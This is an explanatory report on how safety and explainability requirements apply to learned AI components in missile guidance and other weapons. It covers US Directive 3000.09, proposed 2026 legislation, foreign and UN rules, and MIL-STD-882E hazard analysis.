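# Safety and explainability requirements for AI in missile guidance and other weapons systems, and how they are verified

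## Learned software in a guided weapon, and the ways it can fail

A guided weapon is a munition that steers itself toward a target after launch, such as a missile, an interceptor or a one-way attack drone. Software has controlled these weapons for decades, and for most of that time people wrote it line by line. Some of the software now consists of learned components, which are produced by training on data and are usually neural networks. Safety requirements limit the harm that a weapon may do to anyone or anything other than its target. Explainability requirements concern whether the people responsible for a weapon, such as its engineers, its operators or an accident investigator, can get a correct account of why it behaved as it did. Weapon-safety practices were developed for hand-written software, which causes much of the difficulty in applying them to learned components.

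*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) lists missile guidance among safety-critical systems, alongside reactor controls and life support. The report treats safety as a matter of degree. Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is, and a system counts as safe when its risk falls below the level society tolerates in that setting. That level is different for a military aircraft than for the same aircraft in commercial service.

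### From sensor to fuze

A guided weapon's sensor, such as a camera, an infrared imager or a radar, measures the scene ahead. Recognition software uses those measurements to distinguish the target from the background, and often to classify the type of target. Together, the sensor and recognition software make up the seeker. Guidance software then uses the target's estimated position and motion to work out how the weapon's path should change, and flight-control software moves the fins or adjusts the thrust to make that change while keeping the weapon stable. The fuze keeps the warhead safe during handling and launch and sets it off at the intended moment. Many weapons also need navigation software to bring them to the right area before the seeker can start looking for the target.

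Later stages in this chain do not correct a wrong identification made earlier, because guidance and flight control steer accurately toward whatever object the recognition stage gives them. The weapon's chain is also part of a longer one. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021), a US Naval Postgraduate School study, divides an air-defense engagement into sensing, communicating, engaging and assessing whether the shot worked. Learned software can influence the choice of target before any missile is launched.

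In public sources from 2025 and 2026, learned components appear most often at the recognition stage. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reported for The New York Times that both Russia and Ukraine use drones with "last mile" AI, in which a remote pilot picks the target and software handles only the final approach. Ukrainian investigators have found the same small commercial computer in four families of Russian weapon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. One is the V2U, an attack drone in combat use since February 2025. Another is an upgraded Shahed drone, in which a Ukrainian general said the computer performs object recognition. A third is a new cruise missile, for which there is less published evidence, because finding a chip that can run a neural network does not establish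 what the missile's makers use it for. The Israeli company Rafael advertises its Sea Breaker missile as using deep learning for both target recognition and navigation, with optional human supervision over a datalink (Autonomy Global, *AI-Enhanced Sea Breaker Missile Brings Autonomous Precision Strike to GNSS-Denied Seas*).

The fourth Russian family is the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone. One killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026. Operators had programmed it to fly to a particular gas station, where software trained to recognize objects such as propane tanks was to choose the exact point of impact. Kramer's sources were Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the forensic team. His newspaper photographed the computers in two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia, the manufacturer, confirmed what they were. The drones had no antennas, which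 suggests that nobody was piloting them.

Elsewhere the work is still in trials or research. ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones* reports that the US Army has tried out its aided target recognition software with an operational unit and plans a live flight test in Arizona. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army researchers eye AI and machine learning for navigation and guidance* (2026) describes learned guidance for gun-fired shells as an Army research topic in March 2026. The Doolittle Institute's *Research Area 3*, a call for research on weapon seekers, invites work on both learned and traditional algorithms, including studies that would give "a better fundamental understanding of their operation and limitations". The request for such studies suggests that these algorithms are not yet well understood.

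Fuze designers have traditionally relied on independent interlocks that release only when the weapon experiences the physical conditions of a real launch. The public accounts of the weapons above describe no learned component in that role, although this is weak evidence because makers publish little about fuzes. A network would also have little to contribute, since simple rules can establish that a launch has happened, but not that a shape in an infrared image is a truck.

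### How training produces behavior

A neural network is a large arithmetic formula made of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results together with a constant, and applies a simple function g, for example one that replaces negative values with zero:

output = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The first layer takes in the brightness of an image's pixels. Each later layer takes in the previous layer's outputs, and the last one produces a score for each category, such as "truck" or "river". Image-recognition networks commonly have millions of weights.

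Nobody chooses those weights by hand. In supervised learning, the usual method for recognition, engineers collect images and attach the correct label to each. A training program runs the network on some of the images, measures how far its scores lie from the labels, calculates for every weight which small change would reduce that error, makes the changes and repeats. Written compactly, training looks for weights w that make the average error over N examples small:

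(1/N) Σ L(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ; w) is the network's output for image i, yᵢ is the correct label, and L measures the gap between them. Kramer writes that no one can fully predict what such a system might do. This is because engineers have no way to check in advance the scores for every image the network might receive, even though a network with frozen weights ordinarily gives the same scores for the same image every time.

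The formula also shows why a network can fail in new surroundings. Training lowers the average error on the examples in the data set. The error in use should be similar if the images come from the same mix of places, seasons, sensors and objects, but a different mix, which engineers call distribution shift, removes that assurance. A network trained on vehicles in summer fields may do badly in snow, and it may still give the wrong category a high score, because ordinary training doesn't teach it to flag unfamiliar scenes.

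Weapons are unusually exposed to this problem. Data on an adversary's equipment are scarce because the adversary hides it. Semafor's *Fighter jet uses AI to better identify targets for the first time* (2026) raises this limit in relation to a target-identification test on the F-35. Developers can fill the gap with simulated images, but simulation introduces its own differences from the real world; a Ukrainian expert told Kramer that the Zaporizhzhia drone had been "trained in virtual reality". Opponents also have a strong incentive to make targets look unlike the training data. The US Army gathers its training imagery from a range of environments, which narrows the gap for the conditions that developers anticipated.

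### What a reviewer can trace

Engineers of safety-critical systems have long used the V-model. They work down one side of the V, breaking the needs of the whole system into requirements for each part and then into code. They then work up the other side, testing each part and then the assembled system against the matching requirements. The method depends on being able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it.

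Suppose a weapon is required not to begin homing outside an assigned area. A programmer writes a few lines of code that compare the weapon's estimated position with a stored boundary and keep the seeker off if the position is outside it. A reviewer can identify the lines that meet the requirement. A tester can run them with positions just inside the boundary, just outside it and exactly on it, and can delete them to confirm that the protection disappears. If a line serves no requirement, the reviewer can ask why it is there.

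A requirement that the seeker must not classify a bus as a military truck does not correspond to any line of code in a trained network. The written code around the network only multiplies and adds, and it performs the same operations whether the weights are good or bad. The network's behavior depends on the weights, nearly all of which help recognize many kinds of object. A reviewer who read every weight would therefore learn almost nothing about how the network classifies buses. Changing some weights to correct the bus error may also affect the results for ambulances or tractors, in ways that only new testing will reveal.

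A reviewer can check code written by an AI system against a requirement, as with any other source code. People easily confuse this with reviewing a trained network, where the reviewer has to work from the data, the training record and the test results. A Pentagon instruction that took effect in September 2026 classes AI-generated code as unverified input and requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

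### Missing the target and striking the wrong thing

A guided weapon can have a performance failure, such as an interceptor letting an attacking drone through, or a safety failure, in which it harms people or objects it should not. The US military calls the central case of safety failure an "unintended engagement", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable collateral damage.

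Adjusting recognition software to miss fewer attackers can make it wrongly mark more harmless objects as hostile. In an invented example, a battery of interceptors guards a base. Its software gives every object in the air a score between 0 and 1 and marks those above a threshold as hostile. At a strict threshold, it misses 20 percent of attacking drones and wrongly marks 0.1 percent of harmless objects. The crew lowers the threshold to catch more drones, and the software then misses only 5 percent of them but wrongly marks 1 percent of harmless objects. On a day with 2 attacking drones and 400 birds, airliners and friendly aircraft, the expected number of missed attackers falls from 0.4 to 0.1, while the expected number of harmless objects marked as hostile rises from 0.4 to 4. The rise is larger than the fall because harmless objects far outnumber attackers. A better network can lower both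 error rates, and an operator may catch some mistakes before launch, but setting the threshold for any given network still involves a tradeoff between the two errors.

Faulty training data can lead a weapon to let a hostile attack through or to attack something that is not hostile, as Cruz and colleagues describe in a ship-defense scenario. They reasonably treat both as safety hazards, since an attack that gets through can kill the ship's crew. The two errors still need separate figures, because a single accuracy score for the network would not show which one had improved. A weapon that never fired would have no unintended engagements, but US policy explicitly rules out that solution. The policy aims to reduce such engagements to an acceptable level while the weapon still does its job.

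It can be hard to attribute a real event to a single component, as the deaths in Zaporizhzhia show. The drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. It missed its objective and killed bystanders, and the recognition network may have had no part in this. But the objective was a gas station in a city, so the result would still have been an attack on a civilian site even if every component had met its specification. Testing software against its requirements cannot detect a problem with the mission itself.

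### When a weapon counts as autonomous

Whether a weapon contains learned software and whether it is autonomous are separate questions. The standard US definitions come from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09. An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A specific target group could be a particular formation of tanks or flight of aircraft, but not all tanks of a given model. The definitions depend on the operator's role, not on technical sophistication, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive, which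 Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned in a letter to the defense secretary. The definitions given here are from the January 2023 version.

Homing missiles that lock on after launch are hard to classify because no person confirms the target. The operator fires the missile toward an area, and its seeker switches on during the flight and finds a target there. The directive lists these missiles as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximize the likelihood that, when the seeker switches on, the only targets in its view are ones the operator has already selected. The operator therefore controls the choice of target through where and when they fire. For example, if an enemy ship is alone in that area of sea, the seeker has no other ship to lock on to.

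The label therefore depends on a probability, which in turn depends on how crews use the missile. If a fishing boat drifts into view, the classification stays the same, but only the recognition software can then keep the missile from hitting the boat. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* raises a similar difficulty about groups of targets. If an operator sends drones against a particular tank formation and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive, it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one under the original selection.

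The same article describes Anduril's Altius drones, which could carry out a whole mission alone but reportedly strike only after an operator consents. This policy makes a potentially autonomous weapon semi-autonomous. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, finds and attacks radar transmitters by itself and arguably meets the definition of autonomous. Press reports call the Molniya in Zaporizhzhia fully autonomous, but this is debatable under the US definition. If the target was the gas station, an operator selected it and the software chose only a point on it. If the target was a propane tank, the software selected it from a general class, and the weapon was autonomous.

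### Checking the weapon

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its written requirements, from validation, which checks whether the requirements and the system serve the real purpose in the real setting. A seeker that recognizes 95 percent of the vehicles in a set of summer images may pass verification against a 95 percent requirement, but it should fail validation if the unit that receives it will fight in winter.

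Testing is also divided into developmental and operational testing. Developmental testing takes place during design, to find faults and show that the system meets its specifications. Operational testing takes place both before and after the system enters service, and has typical users work it under realistic conditions, including against an adversary. A flight in Sweden in January 2026 illustrates the difference. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* describes how a drone with onboard AI found several objects on a snowy range, ranked an armored engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. The developers had a pilot on standby and an unbroken radio link throughout. The flight demonstrated that the functions work together on a small aircraft, but it did not establish an error rate, and TechRadar mentions no opponent trying to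 deceive the drone.

US policy requires both kinds of testing for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. A missile that locks on after launch may be exempt from the extra senior approval that many autonomous weapons need, but its seeker must still be tested both ways.

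## Government rules for AI in weapons

Directive 3000.09 sets the most general standard for the tests that US policy requires. It covers the design, purchase, testing and use of armed systems, explicitly including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It does not cover mines, cyber tools, or munitions that an operator steers by hand, such as wire-guided missiles. The directive is an internal Department of Defense order that binds the military services and defense agencies and applies to manufacturers through their contracts. Because it is not a statute, the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

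### What a weapon must do under the Pentagon directive

A weapon must function as anticipated in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures such as jamming or decoys. Engineers can usually predict how a hand-written flight-control program will behave from its code and the physics. They can't determine what to expect of a learned seeker from its weights, so they have to specify separately which targets it should recognize, against which backgrounds and in what weather. The requirement covers only "realistic and practicable" countermeasures, which keeps the task finite. But somebody has to judge in advance what an enemy could do, and an enemy who has watched the weapon in action for a year may be able to do more.

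The weapon must also complete its attack within a time and an area that match the intentions of the commander and operator. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator before continuing. Suppose a commander sends an attack drone to look for a radar truck within a five-kilometer square for 20 minutes. If the drone finds nothing in that time, it may not widen the search on its own. Getting more input from the operator requires a radio link, which a jammer can cut. The unexploded drones that investigators examined in Zaporizhzhia had no antennas, so a weapon built like them could follow this rule only by breaking off the attack on its own.

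The limit on area dates from 2023. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) compares the new directive line by line with the original from 2012, which limited only the duration of an engagement. Paul Scharre, of the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, led the working group that drafted the original. He concludes that the Pentagon can no longer field an autonomous weapon that is unbounded in time and geography. The limits on time and area are probably the easiest of the directive's demands on behavior to verify, since a few lines of ordinary code can compare the time and the weapon's position with stored limits. The area limit works only if the weapon knows where it is, and neither limit protects a civilian bus inside the permitted area.

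Weapons must also be robust enough to minimize the probability and consequences of failures. The directive's glossary defines failure as any loss of intended function or inability to perform as designed. It lists causes including human error, coding errors, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. A missile that chases a decoy has therefore failed under the directive, even though the enemy caused the error. The definition also covers a network that gives the wrong answer when it meets an unfamiliar scene, even if its software ran exactly as written.

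If an operator deliberately chose the wrong kind of target, such as a civilian gas station, the strike would not count as an unintended engagement. The directive covers that case by separately requiring the people who authorize and operate weapons to follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

The directive also sets design requirements. Safety features, cybersecurity and protection against tampering must be appropriate to the harm an unintended engagement or a hijacked weapon could do, so a weapon with a large warhead needs more of them than one with a small warhead. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off. Relevant personnel must be able to audit and explain the technology and data, a requirement Scharre connects with the spread of deep learning after 2012.

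The directive requires testers to confirm that a system's autonomy algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". This requirement is especially relevant to learned software. For a neural network, reprogramming ordinarily means retraining, which is useful if an enemy repaints its vehicles or a seeker turns out to confuse two kinds of truck. But retraining to fix one error can cause new errors on other inputs. The directive therefore requires new testing after changes to check that they have not degraded critical safety features, so how quickly an error can be corrected depends on how fast the testers can work.

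### Confidence without a number

The 2012 directive required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons behaved in these ways. The 2023 version requires them to "provide sufficient confidence" that weapons will do so, which Scharre calls "a softer requirement". For learned components, this softer standard is closer to what engineers can deliver. Trials can show that a network's error rate in stated conditions is probably below some level, but no finite set of trials can ensure how it will score every image it might receive.

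The directive does not specify a required level. A testable requirement would need an error rate, a degree of confidence and a set of conditions, for example 95 percent confidence that the software wrongly marks fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmless aircraft as hostile in clear weather at ranges under ten kilometers. In the earlier example of a base defended by interceptors, changing the threshold raised the expected number of harmless objects marked as hostile from 0.4 to 4 a day. The directive gives an evaluator no basis for deciding whether either figure is acceptable.

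The aim is to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", but the directive does not define "acceptable". The glossary makes clear that minimizing failure does not mean never engaging, so an evaluator also has to consider the attackers that a more cautious setting would let through.

The directive requires the under secretary of defense for research and engineering to oversee work on setting "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomous functions in weapons. Scharre identifies this requirement as another 2023 addition and expected it to help answer how safe an autonomous weapon has to be before officials approve it. But the requirement is part of a sentence about research priorities and has no deadline.

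The same under secretary oversees the writing of "concrete, testable requirements" for all the non-AI elements of a weapon. For the AI elements, the under secretary must work with the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer on testable requirements that put the department's ethical principles for AI into practice. The principle closest to engineering is reliability, which requires an AI capability to have explicit, well-defined uses and to be tested within those uses throughout its life. A team buying a missile with a seeker that uses machine learning must therefore define what the seeker is for, but the principle does not set an acceptable error rate, so the team has to find one elsewhere or use its own judgment.

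### The update ordered in 2026

Those who pressed for the directive to be revised thought it had not kept up with advances in weapons. At a Senate subcommittee hearing in May 2026, Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican from Iowa, pointed to the administration's request for $55 billion for the Pentagon's autonomous weapons group, up from $225 million in the current year. Military Times reported her argument that the department was joining AI-driven targeting to autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, whose position makes him responsible for the minimum thresholds, agreed that the policy "absolutely needs updating". He cited the growth in capability, what adversaries could now do, and lessons from the fighting with Iran. He also said that policy has to account for the different levels of risk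 that autonomous systems carry, and that he expected it to change more often than before.

Neither of them said in the reported remarks whether the performance requirements should become stricter or looser. Sorting weapons by risk could lead to either. It could produce the missing thresholds, with a strict one for a weapon that searches for and attacks vehicles near towns and a lenient one for a mine-clearing robot, or it could move many weapons into a category that receives little scrutiny.

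A presidential memorandum followed in June. The administration presented it as a way to speed up AI adoption, and *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) described it as directing the armed forces and national security agencies to do so. The memorandum allowed 90 days for updating the directive, according to *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, an account of Washington Post reporting in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. That period ended around the beginning of September, and the Pentagon had not published a new version by the end of the month. The January 2023 text is the latest version found as of early December 2026.

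US delegates at the UN arms talks had language on predictable and reliable operation removed from a draft, and Adevărul's account also raises the possibility that this indicates the direction of the revision. It may, since the 2023 directive contains provisions similar to some that the delegates opposed. But this is not strong evidence, because a government can resist an international commitment while keeping much the same rule at home, where it can change the rule whenever it likes.

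### The Senate's proposed rules

Congress could take part of that freedom away. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reports that in June 2026 the committee put a framework for autonomous weapons and military AI into its draft of the annual defense policy bill for fiscal 2027, and approved the draft 18 to 9. The framework would direct the department to "maximize uses" of the technology while writing the existing review process and a set of performance criteria into law.

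The draft is more specific than the directive about what human control involves. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), systems would have to let human operators supervise them, intervene in or terminate their operation, and take manual control through fail-safe mechanisms. They would also have to give controllers adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind each target selection. A separate repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

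Some of this would be hard to apply to a missile. A guided weapon usually destroys its own memory when it hits, so it would have to transmit any record of how it chose its target by radio before impact, and many weapons have no such link. For a learned seeker, engineers could store the images, the scores and the version of the weights, but a reviewer could not read these as "logic". The incident repository looks easier to build and possibly more useful. Near misses are much more common than disasters in most dangerous industries, and collecting them would show developers which scenes their training data had left out.

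The committee's language largely follows a bill that two senior Democrats introduced two days before the committee finished its work. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) copies much of the directive nearly word for word, with some important changes. Under the bill, the director of operational test and evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's independent testing office, "shall ensure" that a system functions as anticipated against adaptive adversaries. This restores the verb used in 2012 and would make the task a statutory duty of one official. The Arms Control Association reports that the committee's text would give the office the same duty, in a year when the administration proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

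The Coons-Reed bill would also sort weapons into two levels based on the danger to human life if a weapon fails to act as designed, although it calls the levels ones of human judgment. The danger is little or none at level 1 and moderate to high at level 2, which would include nearly any missile with an explosive warhead. A weapon's official verification would expire after three years. This suits machine-learning software better than a permanent certificate would, because the scenes and targets it encounters keep changing.

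The bill loosens one of the directive's rules. The directive requires designers to make a weapon stay within its limits and also to make it break off the engagement or consult the operator if it cannot. The bill requires only one or the other. Read literally, it would let designers leave out a way to break off if they had designed the weapon to stay within its limits, even though that design might fail. Another clause would still require the department to give operators a way to deactivate a system that does not behave as intended.

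The exceptions are more important for missile guidance. The Coons and Reed bill would exempt operator-supervised weapons that intercept sudden or massed attacks, a category that includes much of air and missile defense. The directive excuses many of these weapons from its senior review but still requires rigorous testing. The bill's testing requirements would not apply to them, because those requirements cover only systems under the bill's general policy, which excludes exempted weapons. The directive would still cover these interceptors, but Congress would not have written its requirements into law. These details come from the bill as introduced, and the committee may have changed some of them.

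The House passed its own version on July 22, by 219 votes to 206. According to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, it contains a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department. Both chambers have therefore backed some form of incident reporting at some stage. The Senate had failed to open debate on its bill a week earlier, for reasons largely unrelated to AI. Democrats objected to military action involving Iran and to the level of spending.

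Congress was still negotiating the final bill on November 28, according to *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* (Huber, 2026). *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (Legal 500, 2026) called the bill's future uncertain after elections that gave Democrats control of both chambers from January. The Senate provisions are therefore still proposals, and they will lapse if the bill does not pass before the new Congress convenes.

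### Rules outside the United States

The closest equivalent to the Pentagon's directive is Britain's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. Its first part is a directive that, like the American one, binds the ministry's own staff. It requires teams to apply five principles that the ministry adopted in 2022, one of which is reliability, and to assure AI systems throughout their lives. As in the United States, teams must show that a system is dependable enough for its use, and no single error rate applies to all weapons.

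NATO allies adopted principles of responsible use for AI in 2021 as a political commitment with no means of enforcement. The reliability principle closely follows the Pentagon's in calling for explicit, well-defined uses and testing throughout a system's life, and it adds that NATO or national certification procedures may be used to provide this assurance. An ally that ignored the principle would break no law, but its partners might not accept its test results.

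The European Union's binding rules on AI do not cover weapons, because the AI Act excludes systems that states use exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The European Defence Agency's 2025 white paper, *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence*, offers advice on standards and methods that governments and companies could use to build and assess trustworthy systems, but each member state decides what to require.

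Japan's defense ministry issued guidelines in June 2025 for research and development on defense equipment that uses AI. Officials classify each project as high or low risk according to how much the AI's output affects the equipment's destructive power. High-risk projects must pass legal and technical reviews, and the ministry will not develop fully autonomous lethal weapons. The guidelines are not legislation, but they have practical force because the ministry applies them to projects it funds. The risk criterion suits guided weapons because it separates AI that schedules maintenance from AI that chooses a missile's target.

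India's Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) framework dates from October 2024 and offers guidance to developers and evaluators in the armed forces. Its principles are reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness and privacy, most of which apply to civilian AI as well as weapons.

China's best-known text is a diplomatic paper it submitted to the UN arms talks in 2022, which does not bind its weapons developers. The paper distinguishes unacceptable autonomous weapons from acceptable ones that people can control and suspend. The characteristics of an unacceptable weapon include lethality, a complete absence of human control throughout its operation, no means of termination, indiscriminate effects, and an ability to keep learning and expand its functions beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all of these to be unacceptable, the category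 is very small. It would exclude a homing missile that often mistook tankers for warships, as long as the missile's model weights were frozen after training, because the missile could not keep learning.

### What the UN talks agreed

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts specific weapons, such as blinding lasers. A group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems. The group works by consensus, so a minority of countries can delay any part of the text.

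The experts' draft at the end of 2025, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2026), mostly applied existing law to autonomous weapons. It prohibited using them to attack civilians and required states not to make or acquire any that they could not use in compliance with the law of war. It also relied on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that the chair moved this early in 2026 from a part restating existing law to one on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. A later draft included an ability to deactivate the weapon and assurances that only a human could change its target and mission parameters. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to keep both.

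Negotiators removed some of the wording closest to engineering during the last session. The final report contains no references to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability because Russia, the United States and certain other states insisted on changes, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). It also no longer refers to the design and development of weapons. The United States and Russia insisted on removing a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI, according to Washington Post findings reported in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). Adevărul adds that the two delegations pressed their amendments behind closed doors for about 15 hours on the last day, with roughly ten lawyers each, and smaller delegations could not keep up.

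The group nevertheless adopted the report by consensus on September 4, so states that had wanted the deleted words accepted a text without them. A United Nations transcript records the chair telling a later meeting about the adoption.

The remaining text still states that complying with international law requires human control and judgment, and it restricts systems that cannot comply. A lawyer could argue that this covers unpredictable weapons, because a commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will strike cannot direct it only at lawful targets. But the deletions matter for verification, because engineers determine whether a seeker is predictable when they collect its data and train it, long before any commander decides to use it. The text now mentions neither predictability nor design, so it gives those engineers no requirement to turn into a specification.

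The treaty's members met again in November for a five-day review conference, and on November 21 they agreed that experts should spend two years developing an international instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Most countries wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument remained possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

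The talks have produced no international requirement, binding or advisory, that an autonomous weapon be predictable or reliable. If the experts start from the September text, they will need consensus to restore those words. By September, 70 voting members of the treaty had said they supported negotiations, which is a majority but short of the consensus the rules require.

### Whether the wording is too loose

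Critics object most often to "appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase at the center of US policy since 2012. The Arms Control Association observes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. The same complaint applies to "sufficient confidence" and "acceptable levels". If none of these terms has a stated minimum, an official who wants to approve a weapon can always find the evidence sufficient, and outsiders have no figure to prove otherwise. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch, quoted in Adevărul on the UN text, expects weak rules to lead to more civilian harm and less accountability for it.

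The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly. In a working paper for the experts' last session, the ICRC (2026) also proposed restricting the remaining autonomous weapons to targets that are military "by nature". A tank meets that test, but a gas station can become a lawful target only through its use, location or purpose, which recognition software cannot establish from its shape. The restriction would therefore limit autonomous weapons to the kinds of objects that a seeker has some chance of identifying. A ban on unpredictable weapons would be harder to apply, because every learned component is unpredictable to some degree and a treaty would have to set a limit.

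American officials have long replied that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because the right amount of human judgment depends on the weapon and the situation. A ship's crew under missile attack may have seconds to respond, while a commander planning a strike on a depot may have days. Turkey's delegate took a similar view of the experts' final report, saying, according to a United Nations transcript, that its references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and should not be read as requiring constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. Russia and the United States maintain that existing law is enough.

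The need for flexibility is a persuasive argument against fixed rules on human judgment, but a much weaker one against fixed rules on reliability. A rule that required an operator to confirm every target would make it impossible to defend people against a large drone attack. For reliability, officials could set one maximum error rate for ship-defense interceptors and another for drones that hunt vehicles, and keep all the flexibility they need. The Pentagon accepted this in 2023 when it made an under secretary responsible for setting minimum thresholds.

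A better reason for not publishing the numbers is that an enemy could learn from them how often a weapon makes mistakes and in what conditions. That risk would justify classifying the thresholds, but not doing without them. Legislators can read classified material, so the department could give them the figures, for example in the annual report that the Coons-Reed bill would require until 2037.

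## Hazard analysis and the level of rigor for software

Developers who follow Directive 3000.09 have to analyze hazards under an older Department of Defense standard, *MIL-STD-882E*. The department published it in 2012 for use on any system it buys, and it binds a manufacturer when a contract invokes it. It is meant to prevent mishaps, which are events that unintentionally kill or injure people, destroy equipment or damage the environment. An anti-tank missile causes a mishap if its seeker mistakes a bus for a military truck and it kills the passengers, but not if it kills an enemy crew as intended.

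An amendment of September 2023, known as Change 1, made harm to civilians explicit by adding a definition of civilian harm and including civilian-harm requirements among the examples of requirements that a program has to identify. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, traces the amendment to a Pentagon plan for reducing civilian harm, which called for safety reviews of future weapons to consider features such as the ability to abort an attack after launch. Under the amendment, a missile program must find out whether any civilian-harm requirements apply to it, but these additions do not oblige it to build in an abort function.

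### From a hazard to a risk level

Engineers first look for hazards in the hardware, the software, the connections between parts, the intended use and the operating environment. They enter each hazard in a tracking system that both the manufacturer and the government can consult, and rate how severe the resulting mishap could be. A catastrophic mishap involves a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. The lower categories, in descending order, are critical, marginal and negligible. In a negligible mishap, no injury causes anyone to miss a day of work and the financial loss is under $100,000.

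The engineers then rate how likely the mishap is, from "frequent", meaning often in the life of one item, down to "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million. A matrix combines the two ratings into a risk level of High, Serious, Medium or Low. Suppose a rocket motor could ignite in storage and kill someone. The severity is catastrophic, and if the likelihood is "remote", the risk is Serious. A better igniter might make the accident improbable and lower the risk to Medium. The matrix has no Low rating for a hazard that can kill, so engineers can lower the risk further only by eliminating the hazard.

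To reduce a risk, engineers must consider remedies in a fixed order. They first try to eliminate the hazard through design, then to change the design so that the mishap is less likely or less severe, then to add protective devices, then warnings, then procedures and training. For catastrophic and critical hazards, they should avoid relying on procedures and training alone. If a seeker confuses buses with trucks, only telling crews not to fire near roads would therefore be a poor remedy. After the engineers check that their remedies work, an official with the proper authority must accept the remaining risk before anyone is exposed to it. The program continues to look for new hazards while the weapon is in service.

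### How control replaces probability for software

For software, engineers keep the severity rating but replace probability with the amount of control the software has. The standard defines five control categories. Software in category 1, "autonomous", controls potentially dangerous hardware, and nothing else can detect an error and safely intervene in time to prevent a mishap. In category 2, "semi-autonomous", independent safeguards or an operator have time to intervene. In category 3, "redundant fault tolerant", something or someone else must complete the software's command, and several independent mechanisms guard against each hazardous condition. Category 4 software only provides information for an operator's decisions, and category 5 software has no bearing on safety.

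Severity and control category together give a software criticality index from 1, the most demanding, to 5:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the level of rigor, the minimum set of analysis and test tasks for that software. Index 4 requires only safety testing. Index 3 requires in-depth safety testing and adds analysis of the requirements and architecture. Index 2 adds analysis of the design, and index 1 adds analysis of the code.

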